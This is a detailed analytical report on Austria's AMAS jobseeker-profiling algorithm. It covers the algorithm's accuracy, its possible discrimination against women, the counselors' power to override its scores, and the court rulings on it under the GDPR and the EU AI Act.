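Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, point out that the published figures measure precision, which is the share of people placed in a group who belong there. Accuracy is the share of all people whom a model sorts correctly. Suppose 30 of 100 jobseekers will find work quickly. A model that picks 30 people and gets 24 right misses six, so its precision is 80 per cent and its accuracy is 88 per cent. A model that picks ten and gets eight right has the same precision, but it misses 22 and its accuracy is 76 per cent.

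The low group was small at first but grew with time out of work. It contained 45 per cent of cases with complete records after 12 months and 65 per cent after 24. At 24 months, 91 per cent of the forecasts for this group were right. In Vienna, 29 per cent of people with fragmented careers were in the low group from the beginning. Holl and colleagues give hit rates for only nine selections of cases, so readers cannot tell whether all 96 models performed as well.

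### What each group was to receive

In its letter to the Ombud, the AMS promised to look for suitable jobs for everyone, whatever their chances. The amount and kind of other help would differ:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Service desk, low intensity | AMS counselor, more frequent meetings | AMS counselor or an outside support service |
| Programmes | No longer courses | Main focus of spending on training and job subsidies | Costly programmes only if success seemed likely |

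The AMS argued that long courses tended to keep people in the high group unemployed longer. For the low group, it planned a new kind of outside service with at least twice as much contact as an AMS counselor could offer. It had piloted this service and called the results encouraging. It was also considering higher wage subsidies for employers who hired people with poorer long-term chances.

Critics concluded that people in the low group would get less support. Allhutter and colleagues note that the AMS justified the plan by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with poor prospects, and that the new service was meant to use fewer resources. The AMS later told the court that the low group would keep 90 to 95 per cent of its measures. Both claims can be true if the few restricted measures are the expensive ones, because the AMS could then spend much less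 on the group while still offering it most kinds of help.

The AMS's internal targets give some support to the critics. According to Marte-Huainigg, in 2020 the target for training success covered only the medium group, and the scorecard measure of programme success left out the low group. Training someone from the low group would therefore not have changed an office's results on these measures, whether or not the person found a job.

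The plan also assumed, without testing, that the costly programmes worked better for the medium group. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. They rebuilt the profiling model and sorted people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into the groups they would have been in. They then compared participants in four kinds of programme with similar non-participants over up to five years.

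All four programmes increased unsubsidised employment. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in social enterprises clearly worked better for the low group than for the medium group. Grants for course fees had a similar effect in both when measured in percentage points. Only training by outside providers had a larger effect in the medium group on that measure, and even there the low group gained more relative to its starting point. (To take invented figures, a rise from 10 to 15 per cent in work is smaller in points than a rise from 40 to 47, but larger in proportion.)

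Eppel and colleagues concluded that shifting these programmes to the medium group would probably not make them more effective. They suspect that the AMS had compared the groups by how many participants were in work afterwards. More participants from the medium group had jobs, but more of them would also have found work without help. The evaluation of Kentucky's model had pointed to the same problem.

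The unions and the Chamber had an interest in defending access to programmes, and the researchers had to reconstruct the groups from past records. Still, the researchers' study was the first empirical test of whether AMAS was suitable for directing programmes. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), the labour ministry had promised an outside evaluation of the launch, but the data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020, before the planned launch.

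### The dispute over discrimination

The deductions for women and for care duties caused a public controversy after the equation was published in October 2018. Critics objected that a public service was marking women down because employers treated them worse. The model also counted care duties only for women, which strengthened the objection because it seemed to build a traditional division of labour into the software.

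The AMS replied that its model described disadvantage but did not cause it. In its regressions, care duties had affected the job chances of unemployed women but not those of unemployed men. The choice of base group did not affect the results either. With older people as the base, the model would have shown a bonus for youth instead of a deduction for age. The AMS acknowledged to epicenter.works that prejudices in the labour market would also appear in AMAS. Its example was a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness and can no longer work in his profession. If the model left out his age and health, it would rate his chances as excellent, and he would hardly feel that the AMS took him seriously.

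The AMS's main argument was that it needed to see disadvantage to offset it, through programmes for women, older people, people with disabilities and others. This works only if a lower score brings more help, as it did for people placed in the medium group, which was the best funded, rather than the high group. Among jobseekers with complete records at the start of unemployment, 39 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women were in the high group, while 58 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women were in the medium group. The deductions therefore probably brought more women into the medium group than they pushed out of it.

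The argument is weaker for the medium and low groups, because jobseekers with lower scores got more contact but less access to costly programmes. The AMS admitted in its letter to the Ombud that low chances might exclude people from some programmes, and that indirect unequal treatment was possible in such cases. It pointed to separate budgets as protection. Part of the money was reserved for people over 50, who were over-represented in the low group. Refugees were also over-represented in that group, but the minister's targets no longer made them a priority. They would be offered the outside service more often than others, without a reserved budget to make up for any programmes they lost.

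Allhutter and colleagues doubt that the model was a neutral description. The AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but AMAS used almost only data about jobseekers, so an employer's reluctance to hire women over 50 appeared as a fact about the women. Most of the characteristics the model used were also beyond a jobseeker's control.

They also warn of a feedback loop, because the AMS updated the model with new data every year. If people in the low group got less effective help and so found fewer jobs, the next year's data would seem to confirm that they had poor chances. Successful help would make the old forecasts look wrong. Allhutter and colleagues quote a related point from Austria's Ombudsman Board, that if the AMS's forecasts of poor chances kept coming true, its support had not improved those people's prospects.

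They also criticize the model for adding up separate deductions, as though the disadvantage of being an older migrant woman were the sum of the disadvantages of being older, a migrant and a woman. This is true of the short equation. The version with 371 terms allowed for many such combinations, but only within the same broad categories. For example, it treated citizens of all countries outside the EU as one group.

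### A test on young jobseekers

Researchers later tested the AMS's coefficients for young adults using survey and administrative data from 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They set aside 30 per cent of the sample, about 200 people, for the evaluation. Only the short-term target was relevant, because people under 25 could not be in the low group.

The model sorted 67 per cent of the 200 jobseekers correctly. Only half of those it placed in the high group found three months' work, compared with the 73 per cent that the AMS's documentation reported for this model. The high group included only 15 per cent of the jobseekers who did find that much work. These rates imply that the model placed only about 20 people in the high group, and that placing nobody there would have been about as accurate.

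The model overestimated young women's chances relative to young men's, the opposite of the bias raised in the public debate. Young women in this sample were nine percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to put them in the high group. It was also more likely to predict quick success for women who then stayed out of work than for men who did. Under the AMS's plan, those women would have missed out on support as a result.

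The researchers could reduce the gap considerably by adjusting the model's results separately for women and men, but the adjusted AMAS model sorted people less well overall. The evidence is limited because the sample was small, came from one city and predated the model, and because the researchers had to substitute survey answers for the AMS's data on health and care duties. Although the test does not show how AMAS would have treated a 50-year-old woman in Carinthia, it shows that the 80 per cent figure did not apply to every group of jobseekers and that nobody could tell from the minus sign in the published equation which sex the errors would hurt.

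## What Austrian counselors were promised, and whether they could use it

The AMS knew some of its forecasts would be wrong and relied on counselors to correct them. In April 2019 its board chair, Buchinger, told the Ombud for Equal Treatment that AMAS was "only an assistance system". The AMS expected counselors to question the scores, discuss them with jobseekers and change them if necessary. That August the AMS told epicenter.works that the score was a "second opinion", which counselors had to compare with their own impression of the client. The labour ministry (BMASGK) went further and promised in its leaflet that the counselor would always decide which group a person belonged in.

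### One jobseeker's path through the procedure

Suppose a 44-year-old man with only compulsory schooling has been out of work for six months, and AMAS calculates a 22 per cent chance that he will work for at least six of the next 24 months. Under the procedure the AMS planned, this score would put him in the low group. According to Marte-Huainigg's training slides, his counselor would see his short-term and long-term chances, the computed group and usually a short text naming characteristics that stood out among people with similar careers. In his case, these might be his schooling and how little he had worked in the past four years.

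The counselor then had to interview him. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) judgment on AMAS, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), summarises the AMS's internal guideline for these interviews. The counselor and the jobseeker had to discuss what he wanted, his career so far, why he was out of work and what his chances were. The score was a starting point for this conversation, and the counselor decided on a plan only afterwards.

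Counselors had a script for awkward questions, the AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, dated December 2019. If a jobseeker asked why the counselor rated his chances so low, the suggested answer was that the rating came from a calculation, not a personal opinion. The counselor could then name the two factors that had counted most. If he asked the AMS to delete his score, the counselor was to refuse because the AMS needed it for its legal duties. Counselors were also supposed to focus the conversation on the person's opportunities, not the percentages.

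During the interview, the man says he has just moved from a hostel into his own flat, has agreed on a plan to repay his debts and wants to train as a metalworker. AMAS took no account of housing, debts or motivation. The counselor decides that he belongs in the medium group and enters this in a separate field, which also has room for a reason. In the words of the script, "my assessment always counts more than the computer". Counselors could not change the calculation itself, so the computed group stays in the file next to the counselor's.

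If the counselor had accepted the computer's classification and the man had not, the counselor would have had to note his objection in the care agreement, which set out the next steps for him and the AMS. He would still have stayed in the low group unless he could change the counselor's mind.

### What the final say covered

Marte-Huainigg lists two cases in which the counselor did not have the final say. In the first, an AMS rule set the person's group, as it did for everyone under 18. In the second, a *Perspektivencheck*, an assessment by an outside provider, reached a different result from the counselor's. Another slide in the same set mentions only the first case. The AMS planned to offer the *Perspektivencheck* to people at risk of being placed in the low group, so an outside assessor could have overruled the counselor in the invented man's case. A human would still have made the decision,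 but not always the counselor, contrary to the ministry's promise.

How useful the final say was also depended on how strictly a jobseeker's group determined the help they could get. In Poland, counselors usually had to move people out of Profile III before they could offer them a regular programme. Austria's plan was looser, although the details were still open. People in the low group could get costly programmes if success was likely, and according to Buchinger's letter, the counselor or the outside support service would judge that. The counselor could then have approved the metalworking course without changing the man's group. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that summarised the 2025 court ruling on AMAS, describes a stricter rule that excluded the low group from expensive specialised training. Under that rule, the counselor would have had to change his group first.

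Austrian counselors also had some discretion over inputs, but much less than Polish counselors. They recorded facts such as a client's education and last occupation, and if they corrected an entry, AMAS used the new information in its next monthly calculation. The training slides warned that an outdated job offer left in a file could distort the result. But information about the man's debts or his new flat could not have raised his score, because the model had no variable for either.

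### The safeguards

The AMS described several other measures to keep counselors from simply accepting the computed group. Most of them appear in PPC Land's summary of the ruling.

| Safeguard | How it was meant to work |
|---|---|
| Training | Counselors learned to consider what the model left out, including motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications |
| Explanation | A text in the client's file named the characteristics that stood out |
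| AMAS representative | Someone in each regional office checked whether a score was plausible if a counselor doubted it |
| Protected corrections | AMAS could not overwrite a counselor's change |
| Monitoring | Offices tracked changes and could intervene if a counselor routinely accepted the scores |
| Ombudsman | Each office had someone to handle complaints about assessments |

AMAS recalculated everyone's chances each month, so without protection for counselors' corrections, the man could have been back in the low group a few weeks after his interview. Training on qualifications addressed another gap, since the model put someone with an upper-secondary diploma in the same education category as someone with a medical degree.

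The explanations were less useful. According to Marte-Huainigg, about 30 per cent of clients had no explanation, because the AMS produced them only for people with complete records. This left out young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers, so counselors had the least information about the clients whose histories were hardest to interpret. The slides also warned that the characteristics named in the text were not the cause of the classification. A counselor could therefore tell the man that his schooling stood out, but not whether an apprenticeship would have put him in the medium group. The AMS planned to revise the texts before the end of June 2020.

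The AMS intended to question counselors who never overrode the model, whereas Poland's log of overrides drew attention to counselors who changed a profile. The Austrian plan could have made overriding a score feel like a normal part of the job. It would also have been hard to apply fairly, because a counselor who made few changes might be careless or might have clients whom the model had placed well.

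### Why critics expected counselors to follow the score

Critics most often objected that counselors had too little time. The data protection authority argued that because appointments had become shorter, counselors might routinely adopt the computed value. AMAS also added work to each appointment, because counselors had to tell jobseekers the result, explain it, discuss it and give reasons if they overruled it. The AMS answered that outside services would look after more of the people with low chances, which would free counselors' time for the medium group and for job placement.

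But this plan also gave counselors a reason to leave people in the low group. According to the AMS script, a client who accepted the outside service would have fewer appointments with the counselor, and a client who declined it would have an appointment at least every four months. The AMS wanted to see people in the medium group more often. Moving the man up would have given his counselor more work, as moving someone out of Profile III did for Polish counselors.

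Doing so did not help the counselor meet the AMS's targets either. Marte-Huainigg notes that, for the time being, the 2020 targets counted only the computed groups. The man would therefore not have counted towards the training target, which covered only the medium group, even after his counselor had moved him there. The AMS may have had a good reason for this rule, since it stopped offices from improving their figures by reclassifying difficult clients. But it also meant that the AMS ignored the counselor's assessment when measuring the office's performance, even though that assessment was supposed to take precedence over the computer's.

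Critics also expected counselors to treat the score as authoritative. The procedure, as the AMS described it, did not require counselors to record their own assessment before seeing the score. For new clients the score usually arrived the day after registration, so many counselors would have seen this "second opinion" before forming their own. Synthesis Forschung, the firm that built the model, warned against this.

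Deferring to the score could also be reasonable. Among new clients with complete records, 85 per cent of the forecasts for the low group were right. If a counselor picked 20 of these clients at random and moved them to the medium group, about 17 would still not get six months' work in two years, unless the extra help changed their prospects. To do better, the counselor had to know something useful that was not in the model. Knowing about a new flat or a repayment plan might well have been enough. But a counselor could not tell which forecasts were wrong, and would probably remember the clients who were moved up and still did not find lasting work.

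### What the Academy of Sciences and TU Wien researchers found

The fullest study of the counselor's intended role is *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, by researchers at the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences and at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. They analysed eight documents from December 2017 to August 2019, including the developer's two papers, reports by oversight bodies and the AMS's replies to questions, to find recurring ways of describing and justifying the system. They did not interview counselors or observe appointments, because the AMS had not yet settled how the system would work in practice.

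The researchers could use the documents to trace how the counselor's role had developed. Synthesis's first paper, from October 2018, did not discuss how counselors would use the scores. Its second, on the system's "social compatibility", came out in May 2019, after the Ombud for Equal Treatment had sent the AMS 20 questions. The researchers also found a contradiction in how officials defended AMAS: officials praised the scores as objective and precise, but when someone pointed out a weakness, they answered that the counselor would correct it. Counselors therefore had to use the scores to work faster and also find time to check them.

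The researchers found nothing in the documents about a formal process for jobseekers to demand an explanation of their classification. The AMS may have partly fixed this later, since the script for counselors dates from December 2019 and the court heard about ombudsmen. The study is therefore better evidence of how little the AMS had worked out before the pilot than of the final safeguards.

The researchers warned that counselors might end up "rubber-stamping" the scores because they had little time and could not see when a forecast was wrong. They also thought that a low score might confirm a counselor's prejudice against certain clients. They based these predictions on the rarity of overrides in Poland and on a 2017 study of employment services by Penz and colleagues, which described short appointments and heavy workloads in Austria before AMAS.

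This evidence makes the prediction plausible, but Polish counselors worked under different conditions. They had no training encouraging them to depart from the profile and no AMAS representative to consult, and their software warned them that it registered every change. If the Austrian safeguards had worked as planned, counselors there might have made more changes. But the workload and the extra appointments that came with moving someone up were similar in both countries, and the safeguards did little about either.

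The Academy's institute, the ITA, also carried out a larger project on AMAS with TU Wien for the Chamber of Labour, again an interested party. It drew on internal AMS documents as well as published ones. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021), which summarised the results, still only predicted how counselors would behave. It argued that with so many new tasks and so little time, they would probably accept the score uncritically. The project recommended new skills for counselors and a right for jobseekers to object, which would have given the man in the example more than a note in his care agreement.

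### A pilot without published override figures

The AMS began testing the system at the end of 2018 (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager 2020, *AMS Algorithm on trial*). In April 2019 Buchinger told the Ombud that the service had so far only analysed and categorised people and had not yet "treated" anyone on the basis of the model. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides from March 2020, staff would train and practise until the end of June, and the new strategy would start on 1 July. Mandatory use was later planned for 1 January 2021, but the data protection authority's ban took effect that day, so mandatory use never began.

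Neither the AMS nor the ministry has published figures on how often counselors changed a computed group during the pilot. *Einsatz des AMS-Algorithmus* (Kocher, 2021), the labour minister's answers to questions from members of parliament, reports that no one had reviewed the system before the test phase. The AMS had analysed the accuracy of its forecasts but had planned an evaluation only for the nationwide launch, and none would take place because AMAS was no longer in use. The outside research promised in the ministry's leaflet was supposed to start in 2019, but the March 2020 slides still listed preparations for it among the next steps.

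It may no longer be possible to fill the gap. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the 2025 ruling that the ban had also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the service had to delete all its work on AMAS. Kopf valued the lost work at about €2.5 million. If the deleted data included the counselors' own entries, nobody can now count how many differed from the computed groups. PPC Land writes that the AMS continued a voluntary pilot during the court case, but this is hard to reconcile with the deletion or with Kocher's statement in August 2021 that AMAS was not in use and that the AMS had restored its earlier guidelines.

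In its report for 2018, Austria's Ombudsman Board wrote that counselors' assessments had been "rather more negative" than the software's. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* quotes this remark without any figures. Defenders of AMAS took the difference as a sign that the software was more objective, while the paper suggests that counselors might simply have been more cautious. If this pattern was general, counselors who used their final say freely might have moved more people down than up. The computed score could then have protected the man in the example from a pessimistic counselor. Critics worried mostly that counselors would accept low scores too readily, but counselors could also have replaced a higher score with a lower one.

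Override figures from the pilot would have shown how often and in which direction counselors changed clients' groups, and whether the rate differed between offices. But they would have been a poor guide to how counselors would use overrides once the system was mandatory. At least in the early months, a client's group had no effect on the help they received, so counselors had little reason to correct it. They might have made more changes once a place on a course depended on the group, or fewer once they had to explain each change to a client while others waited.

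The AMS also lacked evidence for its August 2019 claim to epicenter.works that the model combined with counselors' corrections "certainly" gave the best results. To test this, it would have had to compare the corrected group assignments with the computed ones and with forecasts by counselors who had not seen a score, then wait up to two years to see who had found work.

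## How regulators and courts judged the Austrian counselor's role, 2020 to 2025

Austria's data protection authority opened a review of AMAS on 10 March 2020, while the AMS was still training counselors to use it. The AMS supplied detailed documentation on 11 August, according to PPC Land, and the authority banned the system five days later. Courts then ruled on the dispute three times in five years.

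The authority and the AMS disagreed about whether the AMS had a legal basis for calculating jobseekers' chances. They also disagreed about whether the counselor's final say kept AMAS outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The AMS could lose the case on Article 22 even if it won on the legal basis.

### The ban of August 2020

The authority prohibited the AMS from processing data with AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court summarised the authority's reasons in its judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

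Most of the data protection authority's objections concerned the legal basis. Under Austria's Data Protection Act, a state authority needs a sufficiently specific statute to interfere with the secrecy of personal data. The AMS had pointed to provisions of its governing statute, but the data protection authority found that these described only the service's general aims and tasks. It also argued that profiling created "informational added value". The AMS already knew a jobseeker's age, schooling and health, but the IC value was new information about that person, so the statute had to mention it expressly.

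On Article 22, the authority conceded that the AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to counselors. But it objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review whether staff followed them. It also could not rule out that counselors would sometimes base a decision on the score alone.

Almost any decision aid would fail the test set by the last objection, because no agency can guarantee that none of its employees will ever accept a computer's result without thinking. The objection about the guidelines was more specific. If the AMS had given counselors the final say through an internal instruction, it could presumably also remove it that way, and a jobseeker would have had no statute to cite. The Polish override had the same weakness, since it came from an unpublished ministry handbook.

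### The first reversal, December 2020

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The judges found a legal basis in section 25 of the AMS's statute, which lists the personal data the service may process when essential to its tasks. They also considered a well-functioning labour market a substantial public interest, which mattered because AMAS used health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

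The judges saw no added value in profiling. They reasoned that a counselor who assesses someone's chances from the same data also has to weigh that data, and that the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing do not distinguish between weighing by a person and by a computer. Their reading of those rules is reasonable, but it poorly describes how AMAS works. A counselor who knows that a man is 44 and has only compulsory schooling does not know that he has a 22 per cent chance of lasting work, because that figure comes from the records of other jobseekers.

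The judges then read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. AMAS only gave counselors information, and counselors still made the decision. The AMS's statute makes the guidelines binding on all parts of the service, so the judges also rejected the claim that they were not binding.

The authority had argued that shorter appointments might lead counselors to adopt the computed value routinely. The judges answered that it had confused whether the processing was lawful with whether the AMS prevented improper use of it. The second question lay outside the case. They added that the authority itself had described the AMS's internal precautions as adequate.

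This reasoning let the judges assess AMAS by its written procedure alone. It also meant treating routine acceptance of scores as a kind of misuse by individual counselors. But the AMS set appointment lengths and caseloads, and a counselor who accepted a score for lack of time would hardly have been misusing the system.

After the ruling, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that nationwide use of AMAS could begin in the spring. But the AMS had already deleted its work on the system that autumn, and the data protection authority appealed. The judges had allowed an appeal because Austria's highest courts had not yet ruled on profiling under the GDPR.

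### What the EU Court of Justice decided about SCHUFA

The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the EU's Court of Justice to decide case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks. A German court had asked whether calculating this probability was already an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank decided whether to lend.

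On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it was, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court gave this word a broad meaning. It covers any act that can significantly affect a person, and calculating a probability can be such an act.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the score met this condition.
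3. **The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.** The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The first step, identifying the decision, is the important one. If the decision is the bank's refusal, a bank employee who reads the file can prevent it from being "solely" automated. If the decision is the score, the employee matters only under the third condition, which concerns how strongly the score guides what the employee does. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a person takes part in every case.

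The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in people's protection. People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 have a right to meaningful information about how it works. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA could refuse to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

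A score that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies. A national law that creates an exception must contain safeguards, such as suitable statistical methods, measures to correct errors and a right to contest the decision.

The Supreme Administrative Court applied the Court of Justice's ruling to AMAS, although the reasoning in that ruling arguably does not fit an employment service. The Court of Justice was concerned about a case with three parties, in which one company calculated the score and another acted on it. The AMS did both, so it could not have refused to explain a score on the ground that someone else had made the decision. But if the ruling had not applied, an agency could have avoided Article 22 by calculating its scores in-house.

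### The legal basis: a win for the AMS in 2023

The Supreme Administrative Court issued its judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The court first considered the legal basis and agreed with the AMS on that point.

Austrian law distinguishes between an agency using the state's power to command and dealing with people much as a private organisation would. The AMS does both, and it uses public authority when it decides on unemployment benefit, to which people have a legal right. The data protection authority argued that job placement was inseparable from benefits, so the strict rule in the Data Protection Act applied. The AMS replied that it used AMAS only to choose support, not to match people with vacancies.

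The court held that the deciding factor was the legal means parliament had given the AMS. Counselors had no coercive powers when they gave advice, and jobseekers had no legal claim to any measure in their care plan. The AMS could not cut someone's benefit directly on the basis of the plan either. Counseling was therefore a private-law activity, and the strict rule did not apply. The official headnote, reproduced in JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2023/12/21 Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), applies this conclusion to counseling and care plans in general, so it matters for any later system the AMS builds for the same purpose.

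When a jobseeker and the AMS, Austria's public employment service, cannot agree on a care plan, the law lets the regional office set one alone, although it must take the jobseeker's interests into account as far as possible. Jobseekers also have no competing employment service with the same public budget where they could request a training place.

The AMS still needed a legal basis under the GDPR, and the court found that the AMS's statute provided one. A statute has to describe the public task clearly but does not have to name every calculation that serves it. This one listed the data the AMS could use, and jobseekers could foresee that the AMS would use them to assess their chances of finding work. The only health problems AMAS included were those that limited a person's ability to work, and the statute prohibited the AMS from disclosing health data to employers.

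Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had expected more detail in 2018, but the Polish statute, unlike the AMS's, did not even list the data that counselors could collect for profiling.

### The final say: no automatic defence

The Supreme Administrative Court considered Article 22 separately and overturned the 2020 ruling on that point. It had no doubt that AMAS was profiling. It held that calculating the IC value was itself an automated decision if the value decisively determined a person's group and so had legal or similarly significant effects.

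The counselor's final say could not change that, because the banks in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. The court warned that the line between the calculation and the human decision might be "purely formal". The AMS's instructions and training could support the view that counselors did not rely exclusively on AMAS to assign groups, but they did not rule out that AMAS was decisive.

Suppose the 44-year-old man in the earlier example tells his counselor about his new flat and his debt repayment plan. The counselor finds both encouraging but leaves him in the low group because 22 per cent is such a poor chance. On the 2020 reading, Article 22 does not apply, because a human considered the case and decided. On the 2023 reading, the conversation alone does not rule out Article 22, because the score may still have determined the result.

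The Supreme Administrative Court left open whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had not established which other factors counselors considered, how much these counted, or how counselors were supposed to use the score. The lower court therefore had to hold an oral hearing and decide again.

If AMAS turned out to be decisive, the AMS would have had great difficulty defending it. The legal basis for processing the data was not sufficient for letting the result decide. The Supreme Administrative Court saw no provision in the AMS's statute that would permit automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and neither contracts nor consent were at issue. The court left a little room for another legal basis, since the GDPR does not always require an act of parliament and the lower court had not looked for an alternative.

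### The ruling of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban, in case W256 2235360-1/36E. According to PPC Land, the court discussed SCHUFA at length and concluded that AMAS did not breach Article 22.

The judges accepted the 2023 test but found that AMAS passed it. They described the counselors' involvement as "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Counselors always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances, and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value in each case. The judges relied on the AMS's instructions, training and controls, including its plan to monitor how often counselors changed a result. They also accepted that counselors would consider what AMAS left out.

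| | SCHUFA | AMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculated the score | A credit agency | The AMS |
| Who had the last word | A bank | A counselor employed by the AMS |
| Information beyond the score | Did not prevent refusals in almost all cases with a poor score | An interview before every assessment |
| Evidence of the score's influence | A finding about what banks did with poor scores | Findings about what the AMS told counselors to do and how it planned to check |

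The data protection authority repeated its argument about informational added value. It also cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation without using their discretion, and warned that the score could influence counselors unconsciously. The judges rejected this because they considered the AMS's precautions sufficient. They saw "no indications" that counselors would treat AMAS "as a decisive factor" despite clear instructions not to.

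On this view, Article 22 did not apply, so the judges did not need to find a law that permitted automated decisions. According to Eurofound, the outcome meant that AMAS was neither prohibited automated decision-making nor prohibited profiling. AMAS was still profiling, as the Supreme Administrative Court had held in 2023, but the GDPR does not prohibit profiling as such.

### How good was the evidence?

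The AMS's many precautions gave the court good evidence that it did not intend the counselor's role to be an empty formality. Luis Alberto Montezuma, a data specialist quoted by PPC Land, takes the ruling as proof that properly implemented human oversight can satisfy the GDPR.

But the AMS had not put this oversight into mandatory daily use, and almost all of the evidence that PPC Land describes concerns the plan. In 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court had asked which other factors counselors took into account and *to what extent*. A list of interview topics shows only which factors they considered. The court had also said that instructions and training could not rule out a decisive role for the score. The 2025 ruling considered the controls as well as the instructions and training, but a plan to monitor counselors does not show what the monitoring would have found.

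In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court of Justice could start from a finding that banks refused nearly everyone whose score was too low. A comparable finding for AMAS would have required data on what share of low-scoring people counselors left in the low group, and on what those counselors had thought before they saw the score. The AMS never published such data, even for its pilot.

Some signs also suggested that counselors might follow the score, since moving a jobseeker up gave the counselor more appointments and no credit towards the AMS's targets. PPC Land's account mentions neither fact. Judges who wanted to know whether counselors could use their final say in practice could have asked why a busy counselor would move someone up.

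The GDPR also places the burden of proof on the organisation that processes the data, which must be able to show that it complies, as the Court of Justice repeated in the SCHUFA judgment. A lack of indications that the AMS broke the rules is weaker than proof from the AMS that it followed them. However, the AMS had deleted its AMAS data because of the authority's ban, so it would have been harsh to hold the missing data against it.

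The authority's evidence was also limited. Research on how people use computer recommendations shows that routine acceptance is a serious risk, but it does not show how AMS counselors would have behaved after this training. The authority had also stopped AMAS before its launch, so everyone had to argue from predictions. If judges always required proof of actual behaviour, no agency could lawfully introduce such a system, because it could collect that proof only by using the system.

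The AMS could have avoided this problem by running a limited trial in which counselors recorded their own assessment before seeing the score. It had time to do so, since testing went on for more than a year before the authority opened its review.

The 2025 ruling therefore supports only the conclusion that the counselor's role was substantial enough in the procedure as the AMS described it. Another employment service that copied the guidelines could not rely on the ruling if its own records showed that counselors hardly ever departed from the score.

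The courts also left several complaints about AMAS undecided. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), writing before the last ruling, see risks to transparency and procedural fairness as well as data protection. The authority had based its ban on the missing legal basis and Article 22, so the courts did not have to decide whether the deduction for women was discriminatory or whether jobseekers should have been able to appeal against the group they were assigned to.

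### What happened to AMAS

The Federal Administrative Court allowed an ordinary appeal in 2020 but not in 2025. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal after the 2025 ruling, but it would have had to persuade the Supreme Administrative Court that the case raised an important legal question. Austrian law gives a party six weeks to file one.

No such appeal seems to have become public. The Datenschutzbehörde's activity report for 2025, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), lists six rulings by the Federal Administrative Court and five by the Supreme Administrative Court, but the AMAS case is not among them. This is weak evidence, because the report covers only selected decisions and might not mention a pending case. VOL.AT describes the annulment of the ban as final.

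The ruling made no practical difference to AMAS because the tool had already been deleted in 2020, although Eurofound's record suggests that the ruling supports continued use of the tool.

Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said after the 2025 ruling that the service would not revive AMAS. He said that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. He felt vindicated and complained that critics had prejudged the system, sometimes even though they knew better. The AMS is continuing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services elsewhere in Europe, according to The International.

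### What the EU AI Act would add

A successor built with newer methods might also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

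Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the AMS could avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by showing that its score was not decisive. The AI Act, by contrast, requires effective oversight of a high-risk system however much weight its users give to the score. But Article 14 of the Act concerns what overseers are able to do and sets no minimum number of overrides, so counselors could still have the power to override the score without using it.

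It is doubtful whether the Act would cover either old system. Officials wrote the questions, points and boundaries in Poland's system by hand, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules made entirely by people. AMAS is a closer case because its developers fitted the model to data. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of established methods such as logistic regression.

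The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that counts as AI only if it also belongs to one of the listed high-risk categories. The employment category mainly covers recruitment and the management of workers. A closer match is the category for systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential assistance benefits and services, but lawyers could dispute whether a training place or a wage subsidy is "essential". If a system falls into a listed category and profiles people, its operator cannot avoid the duties by calling it a preparatory tool.

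None of these duties apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

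## What a low override rate can show, tested against other employment services

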